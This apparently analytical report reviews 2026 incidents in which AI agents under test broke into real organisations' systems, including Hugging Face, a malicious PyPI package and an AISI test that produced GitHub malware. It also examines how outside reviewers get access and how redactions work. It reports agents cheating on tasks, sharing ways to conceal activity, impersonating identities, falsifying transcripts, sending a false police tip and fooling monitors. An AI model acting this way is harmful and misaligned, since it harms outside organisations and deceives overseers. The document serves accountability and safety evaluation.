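Hugging Face and OpenAI also differ on how many attackers there were. Hugging Face refers to "the agent", while the transcripts show that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's records are clearly better on this question, because Hugging Face saw the agents' actions mainly through one hijacked server, where many agents sharing the same access could look like one.

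### Findings that apply beyond the week

The review found that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, entering on July 11 and losing access on July 13. Nothing from before or after the reviewed week weakens these findings, and Hugging Face's logs independently support both dates.

There is now stronger evidence than the outside review had that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Time spent working may explain some of this difference, since agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. But the same pattern appeared in May, when OpenAI accidentally gave agents tasks that depended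 on files they could not reach, and the agents then began probing Artifactory and leaving notes.

The agents' motives in July are a less reliable guide to the rest of the period. In July, most seem to have wanted to understand the scorer. The agent that left the first note in May wanted a missing protein database so that it could do its task. On the wiki, agents mainly exchanged test answers. A reader who assumed the July motive throughout would look for a scorer in cases where the agents may not have been thinking about one.

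The reviewers' conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from people should also be limited to the week they reviewed. On the wiki, agents reportedly shared ways to conceal their activity and discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators. Outsiders can't read those agents' chains of thought, so it's unclear whom they hoped to deceive, but they may have been targeting people, including the moderators.

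The misconduct continued after the attack ended. Over the longer period, it involved a third model in addition to the two in the transcripts, and this model was responsible for part of the July 19 compromise. Outside organisations other than Hugging Face were also affected, even within the reviewed week, when agents misused the server at Modal and an account at another company.

The finding that no agent tried to warn a human applies only to the agents whose transcripts the reviewers searched. Agents that found the notes in May, the wiki in June or the leftover keys on July 19 also had chances to warn a human. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether any of them did.

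## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute search their own test logs

Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for every transcript they read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, already had the records of the tests in which their incidents occurred. Nobody else decided which period or logs they could search. But they could still search in the wrong places, and Anthropic's first count turned out to be incomplete.

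### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. That same day, it found transcripts in which this might have happened and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

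All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluation company Irregular built the environments. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

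Anthropic did not give the first and last dates of the runs it searched. It said it began cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 and that the earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but neither date shows how far back the search went.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how readily Claude attacks real systems, because the total includes every run in which internet access was possible, and Anthropic did not say how many had an open connection. Claude could not have harmed a real system in a run that could reach only simulated machines.

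Anthropic's routine checks had not caught any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 percent of these runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6 percent, and with a 10 percent sample, about 47 percent.

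Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not detected the activity, so a developer that waited for complaints would have missed at least two of the three incidents. Later in the same post, Anthropic wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", which went further than its evidence, since it was still trying to reach the third. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package within an hour, but nothing suggests that PyPI knew an AI model had uploaded it.

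### A fourth incident and a wider search

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, the oldest of the four. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had missed it because, to publish quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search its files, and the agent overlooked an entire set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The total therefore rose because Anthropic searched more records, not because Claude had attacked anyone new or the company had changed its definition.

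Preparing a complete set of records for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had analysed anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times the original number. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subsidiary agents. Anthropic's summary lists these sources but not their dates. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

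The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on sensitivity that the July review of OpenAI lacked. But by the Wilson method used earlier for message tracing, finding four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as about 51 percent. If there were three further incidents, a search of complete records with that sensitivity would miss all three about 12 percent of the time. The four were also favourable test cases, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search and they all came from environments built by the same partner.

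Claude may also miss incidents when it reads the logs. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had been similarly credulous in the OpenAI review. Anthropic used a different tool for the wider search, which did find the PyPI incident, but that search might have missed a less obvious case with equally confident reasoning.

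### Less serious actions in October

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on the live internet. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that they included running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites.

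At least one of these events happened before both earlier disclosures. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's spam filter caught the tip, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department said Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

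Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the four earlier incidents, so they don't contradict its September statement, which covered only cases at least as severe as those four. If the wider search had included the Philadelphia run, Anthropic could have left it out of the results without contradicting itself.

One October case shows how much that threshold matters. Search Engine Journal reported that Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic had described the four earlier incidents as cases in which Claude "gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems", and this case arguably fits that description. One could fairly treat it as less severe, since the model used the access to finish its calculations and not to steal data. But it probably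 belongs in a count of how often Claude has entered a system without permission.

| Disclosure | What Anthropic added | Why the total rose |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | three incidents, in six runs | first search for such cases |
| September 9 | a fourth incident, from January | records that the first search had missed |
| October 9 | false forms, misused access tokens, commands run on a university server | Anthropic reported less severe cases, at least one of which predated July 30 |

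The growing total is therefore weak evidence that Claude's behaviour was getting worse between July and October.

### What rerunning the models changed

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends). In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

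Anthropic could test those claims because it still had the models, whereas nobody could rerun HPIM during the outside review of OpenAI. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI run in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had a plan to pursue.

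Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points after editing what the model had just seen. In replays starting shortly before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. A false belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain that result. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. In 22 percent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

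Replays also weakened one of the more encouraging findings from July. The research model had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. In most of the replays, the same model continued, so the original transcript, though accurate, was a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour.

These experiments are limited because the replays started from transcripts in which the model had already begun to act badly, which may have made it more likely to continue, and because AI systems graded most of the answers. They are still better evidence about motive than the chain of thought alone. Anthropic published them about six weeks after its first account.

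### METR's investigation of the Claude incidents

In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review in which METR would have all the transcripts and could run the relevant models. By September 9 the two organisations had signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. METR will examine all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had not yet studied as deeply as the others.

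The wider date range should let METR look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which the fixed window at OpenAI largely prevented. With access to the models, METR could repeat Anthropic's replays or design its own. The Decoder reported that METR considers being able to run every model involved part of a thorough investigation, and that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The initial term is eight weeks, compared with the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI. If it began on the day of the announcement, it would end on November 4. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet, so the evidence for what caused the incidents still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

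### AISI's 122 runs

AISI discovered its incident through a security alert on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

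AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on two simulated networks. AISI searched all the runs with automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs, between July 25 and July 28. These actions included creating false identities to win approval for malicious code and sending harmful files to real people.

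Here too, outsiders had noticed part of what was happening. The project's human maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that someone also warned publicly that the code contained malware. These people could see the code and the accounts behind it, but connecting the accounts to a government test required AISI's records.

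AISI's figures are enough to calculate a rate, but Anthropic's are not. AISI knew the number of runs, had given all of them internet access and searched every one. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. A window of a few days is enough for this calculation because the rate is per run, not per month.

The models differed greatly, which the average does not show. One run with GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the actions, so the other nine affected runs must have used Mythos 5.

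| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall rate of 8 percent would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and lower if it had left that model out. The rates for individual models are more informative, though each is based on few runs.

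All of these intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used this material. If five of the ten affected runs would have gone as intended without it, the rate at which agents began such activity on their own would be about 4 percent, not 8. AISI also notes that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of actions is a much worse basis for a rate than the number of runs.

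The count of affected runs could also be too low, because any agents still working when AISI shut down the evaluation had less time to misbehave than those that had finished.

The 8 percent figure applies to this evaluation, which AISI examined because it triggered an alert. Such evaluations are likely to have a higher rate of misconduct than typical ones. AISI is now auditing past evaluations, and if it finds no misconduct in several thousand comparable runs, the rate across all its testing will be far below 8 percent.

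The test conditions probably also raised the rate. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. It had not told the agents to avoid real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this setting attacked real targets.

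Anthropic found in tests that the classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the company's July incidents almost at once, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. This is good evidence against applying AISI's rate when members of the public ask a released model to attack something. It is less informative about agents that are given harmless instructions and run into an obstacle, as some did in the October cases.

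The rate can be higher under other test conditions. Anthropic simulated the PyPI incident and had an automated system try to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82 percent of runs, about four times its rate at AISI. Both rates depend on the test conditions, so neither describes the model's behavior in general. Anthropic warns that its figure is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and it doesn't know how often conditions like those in its simulation arise in ordinary use.

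The two organisations' totals are also hard to compare. Anthropic counted everything Mythos 5 did in the PyPI run as one incident, although the model published three versions of the package and then entered another company's database. AISI listed distinct actions separately, so its total of 19 actions, against Anthropic's four incidents, does not mean that AISI had the larger problem.

### Developers that have reported nothing

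Before July 23, Anthropic had reported no such incidents, although one had happened in January. The company had not looked for them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to, and it had not concealed what it knew. Most of the organisations that might have complained had noticed nothing.

Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in one of its May tests. For about four months, a count of public reports would have shown no Google incident in May. The delay alone does not show whether Google found out late or disclosed late. Late discovery calls for better monitoring, but a company that already knows about an incident needs a reason to publish it.

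Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is an opinion, not evidence of a particular case, but the delays at Anthropic and Google make it plausible.

A published statement that a search found nothing is more useful than silence, provided it describes the search. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR promised a more detailed update, but its first statement did not give the number of runs, so readers could not calculate an upper limit on how common such behaviour might be. Anthropic's first scan, which was also quick, missed the January incident.

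The Trump administration responded to the October disclosures by saying that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police the following week. Such a rule could have shortened that delay, but not the 72 days before September 28, when Anthropic did not know there was anything to report.

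## Who decides what reviewers see and publish

Unlike a company searching its own records, outside reviewers need the company's agreement on almost everything, including the dates, the records, the interviews and the text they publish. The terms can differ even between the same parties. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside OpenAI to review how the company monitors its agents. During those weeks, the two organisations also began investigating the Hugging Face attack. The team investigating the attack could tell readers that OpenAI had redacted parts of the team's report, but the monitoring reviewers had no right to disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

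### Terms of access

The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine. Only the August report investigated a single incident. The four assessors in the last row are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all research labs that evaluate AI models.

| Engagement | Dates and questions | Records | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, report of August 26 | OpenAI set the dates; the parties agreed on seven questions, six of them close to METR's own plan | OpenAI selected them and added more when the reviewers asked | Reviewers asked to meet researchers studying the incident and spoke with nine |
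| OpenAI's monitoring, summary of October 22 | July 21 to August 11, on the system as it stood by July 21 | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and premises | Some technical staff |
| Anthropic's risk report, review of October 20 | One section of the August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of that report | None |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, assessment of November 5 | August 12 to October 29, on how far AI was speeding up research | Internal data, including results from unreleased models | About 15 interviews |
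| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see, with exceptions | METR staff work in Anthropic's offices |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November | Narrower for METR than it had proposed; four months for Apollo | OpenAI can withhold some from Apollo and must approve what Transluce sees | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo meets and must approve whom Transluce meets |

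OpenAI alone chose the dates for the August report, but the reviewers had some influence over the records. On August 13 they sent OpenAI a proposal for the data they would need to check that the transcripts were complete, and OpenAI agreed the next day to provide most of it. Wijk and colleagues say the search that produced the final transcripts resembled one they had outlined.

METR had the narrowest access for its October 20 review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with that access can judge whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it cites, but they can't discover an incident the company left out.

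Anthropic offered the widest access five days earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

Two news reports based on Reuters disagree about the exceptions to METR's access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA says Anthropic can redact similar categories of information from METR's reports. If METR can see a document but not publish it, it can at least warn readers that the document affects its conclusions.

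OpenAI's November terms are more restrictive, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed in September to "employee-like access". Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its tone should be treated with some caution, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. The terms for Goodfire are the vaguest, promising "deep access" without defining it.

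A company that chooses the interviewees can steer a review without hiding any documents. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator studying OpenAI's response would want to interview the on-call staff who decided on June 27 that the run didn't need to stop. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could instead offer other employees, who might answer every question honestly but know nothing about that decision.

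### Terms of publication

Wide access helps the public only if reviewers can publish what they learn. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of a company's models.

| Engagement | Payment | The company's control over the text | Could reviewers disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 26 | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes |
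| OpenAI's monitoring, October 22 | METR's policy is to take none | Could redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | No |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | METR's policy is to take none | Could veto the review or redact any part | Yes, and they reported none |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, November 5 | None, but free model use | Could redact any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
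| Employee-level access at Anthropic | METR's policy is to take none | Can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Yes, and can dispute them publicly |

Mother Jones does not report who can redact the findings of OpenAI's four new assessors, or who pays the three besides METR.

The public received only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received on its monitoring, and the summary came out 72 days after the work ended. The August report on the Hugging Face attack came out ten days after the reviewers' last visit. METR and Redwood say they expect future evaluations to be more transparent than the monitoring review.

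A review can be published under older terms than its date suggests. Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR could publish without its approval, but Anthropic still had a veto over the review METR published on October 20, because Jurkovic and colleagues had started that work under an earlier agreement. They expected different terms in future.

A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company edits nothing. Suppose a company commissions four reviews and blocks the harshest. The public sees three favourable reviews, and the reviewers who wrote them can truthfully say that the company redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues give good evidence that Anthropic did not interfere with their own review, but readers can't tell from a published review whether the company blocked a different one.

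Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators. Those in the first tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third tier, which includes METR, combines employee-level access with similar publication rights. An organisation described as an "independent evaluator" may therefore still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

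### What a redaction summary statement tells readers

In a redaction summary statement, reviewers say whether a company removed anything important to their conclusions. METR included one in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The August report on OpenAI opens with a similar statement that the company "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except for redactions the report explicitly notes.

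OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, and the report notes this where it describes the model. The private version of the report also contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers can't check these paraphrases against the originals, which makes it harder to judge why an agent acted.

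The statement also depends on what the reviewers considered important, which was limited by the scope of their review. Wijk and colleagues drew no conclusions about how training had produced the agents' behaviour, because that question was excluded. OpenAI could therefore have removed a revealing detail about training without making the statement false.

A company can also influence a report by commenting on drafts. OpenAI did so four times in August, and its feedback led the reviewers to correct errors and to change structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A redaction summary statement does not list such changes. Jurkovic and colleagues were more informative, reporting that Anthropic's feedback led to minor wording changes and some improvements in method but changed no conclusions.

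METR's statement that Anthropic made no redactions applies only to METR's review, not to the risk report under review. Anthropic's public version of that report differed from the one METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Readers learned of the difference because METR described it in a later review.

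A company can also remove an entire incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which a Claude model criticised Anthropic's assessment of its own models. According to the review, Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, and could have published a version without the sensitive details. A 24-minute review by the company's own product is weak evidence about which incidents matter most, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Without it, readers might not have known that the incident existed.

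If reviewers can't disclose redactions, as in the October 22 summary, a text without a redaction statement may be complete or heavily cut, and readers can't tell which. METR and Redwood did say that they lacked the right to disclose redactions, so readers at least know not to assume that the summary is complete.

### Anthropic's redactions in November

A redaction statement can also warn readers that much of the evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic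 wanted removed.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a conclusion is as likely to be true as false. The published evidence is twice as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false, which raises its probability to 67 percent. The reviewers think the redacted evidence is five times as likely if the conclusion is true. If the reader accepts that judgement, the probability rises to about 91 percent (odds of 10 to 1). The reader has to take this second increase on trust because they can't examine the redacted evidence.

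Another expert might think the redacted evidence is only twice as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, which would make the combined odds 4 to 1, or 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is realistic because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the assessment does not make its evidence transparent.

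Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He said this would increase the risks METR was worried about.

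Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had argued for more openness in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An auditor checking a company's accounts can apply established rules, so outsiders know roughly what the auditor's approval means. A verdict on AI risk depends much more on the evaluator's judgement, which others can't challenge without seeing the evidence.

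McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical details that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for most facts about an incident, such as when agents broke into a system, what they took and whether staff had received a warning. Some details fall into both groups. For example, details of HPIM's training could help a rival, but they could also help explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face. In such cases, a general description would protect more of the company's secrets than full disclosure and tell readers more than omitting the details.

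METR was able to disagree with Anthropic even though Anthropic could redact its work. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day and under the same redaction rights, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own early-warning thresholds. METR says this shorter review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

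Neither November document shows how well the employee-level terms work in practice. McCandlish said the assessment of research speed began well before that arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November documents, but under the newer terms it can demand only narrowly defined redactions.

### Payment and dependence

METR refuses payment, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, since it has no fee to lose if it publishes something a company dislikes. The free model use is harder to judge. At OpenAI, the reviewers spent the roughly $400,000 of credits on analysing OpenAI's records, so the credits were more like a research tool than income. But the reviewers could not have read the transcripts in time without the credits. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limits and switch off the safety filters that initially interfered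 with the analysis.

A company can hold back an evaluator's work even if it doesn't pay for that work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial requirement, but it may not meet a strict reading of the operational one, because its team uses Anthropic's hardware, offices and systems. This dependence is hard to avoid when the records can't leave the building, but it would matter less if the company couldn't withdraw access during an investigation.

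The companies also choose their evaluators. According to NDTV, experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that wants to be invited again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no money.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this influenced some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. The published report supports them to some extent, since it includes many findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the number of agents in the attack and the falsified transcripts. The pressure is more likely to have affected tone, emphasis and which redactions the reviewers contested. Readers can't measure its effect because they have only the final version.

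### The dispute over the August review

METR and Redwood say their investigation at OpenAI sets an excellent precedent for independent reviews of such incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar claim in a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express, pointing out that the company had invited the researchers into its offices and supported publication of their report.

OpenAI deserves considerable credit for the access it provided. It supplied more than a thousand transcripts with their original chains of thought, and said they were unredacted. It also invited the reviewers back twice. The second invitation is the stronger evidence of good faith, because the reviewers had offered to publish with incomplete data, and a company concerned only with limiting damage could have accepted that offer. OpenAI instead collected a fuller set after confirming with its own test how much was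 missing.

OpenAI gave the reviewers more days and records, but it did not widen the period under review or reopen the excluded questions. Critics object mainly to these remaining limits. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the outside investigation "only covered a small part" of what had happened and arguably not the most important parts. He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

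Shlegeris is a well-informed critic, since his organisation's chief scientist took part in the review. His criticism also shows that the hope of future invitations did not silence everyone involved. People can reasonably disagree about which event was more serious, because the Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company. But he is right that, because of the review's dates, readers have independent findings about that attack but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the compromise of its own systems six days later.

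The New York Times also reported that OpenAI "dictated the terms", which is only partly accurate. OpenAI set the dates and had the power to redact, but most of the questions closely followed METR's own plan, and the reviewers helped define the final set of transcripts. The reviewers also secured agreement at the start that OpenAI could not redact their description of the general scope and terms, so critics can see what the review excluded.

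The objection about time is well founded. Cotra told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over its six days at OpenAI, and that it learned some important things about how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Another week would probably have produced more findings. The three-person team did 18 person-days of work on site. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days, more than seven times as many. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows that a company can host outsiders for much longer than OpenAI did.

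OpenAI also had an advantage in preparing its own account, because the reviewers sent it six versions of their report between August 1 and August 21 but saw none of OpenAI's technical report in advance. OpenAI therefore had at least a week to address the apparent conflict between the two accounts of falsified results, and the reviewers had no chance to ask about it.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, disagrees that trade secrets justify tight limits on reviewers. She told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. Her comparison is a good argument for letting reviewers see more, including how OpenAI trained HPIM. It is a weaker argument for letting them publish more, because an inspector can examine a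 confidential design without releasing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, who leads the research nonprofit AI Futures Project, complained that OpenAI could run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". His complaint is broader than one review, but the lack of an outside authority helps explain the review's terms. The reviewers could ask for a wider date range or more time, but if OpenAI refused, their main alternative was to withdraw, leaving the public with only the companies' accounts.

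Later negotiations give mixed evidence on whether the August review set a good precedent. In the week of Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as talks continued and gave up its veto over METR's findings. OpenAI announced more assessors in November, but the terms let it choose which employees Apollo could interview.

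## Evidence standards in law, in proposals and in older fields

In September 2026, OpenAI said the AI industry had no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. According to Fortune, OpenAI was responding to the discovery of its agents' messages on the German wiki, and its statement left out what the company had known and when. OpenAI's claim is partly true, because few laws say which records an investigator should receive after an AI incident or how long a developer should keep them. But OpenAI had examples to follow. Investigators in aviation and cloud security have had to explain serious failures from incomplete records, the EU has a code with deadlines for incident reports, and researchers had published a detailed list of useful records a year earlier.

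### The records missing after Flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plane, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, landed safely. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio. Nobody cut the recorder's power in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency before investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, could retrieve the audio.

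In 2018 the NTSB recommended recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, and European rules have required them on new large aircraft since 2021. Flight 1282 strengthened the case for them, and in May 2024 Congress required them on new airliners and gave airlines six years to fit them to existing ones.

Investigators also lacked records of how the panel had come loose. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it in September 2023, and the plane left without the bolts that should have held it in place. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing's chief executive told Jennifer Homendy, then the NTSB's chair, that the company had no records of the work. According to Carrier Management (2024), Boeing also said it was standard practice to erase video after 30 days. On that schedule, any video of the work would have been gone by the end of October, more than two months before the accident.

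A longer recording would have saved the cockpit conversation, and a longer retention period would have saved the video. Neither change would have helped with the missing paperwork, and the NTSB's power to subpoena records couldn't help either, because nobody wrote the document.

The lesson of Flight 1282 is that companies should keep records for longer than it takes to discover an incident, and should stop automatic deletion as soon as they suspect one. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long discovery takes with AI agents.

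| Incident | When it happened | When someone linked it to an AI agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test agents on GitHub | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | up to 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | August | 44 to 74 days |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
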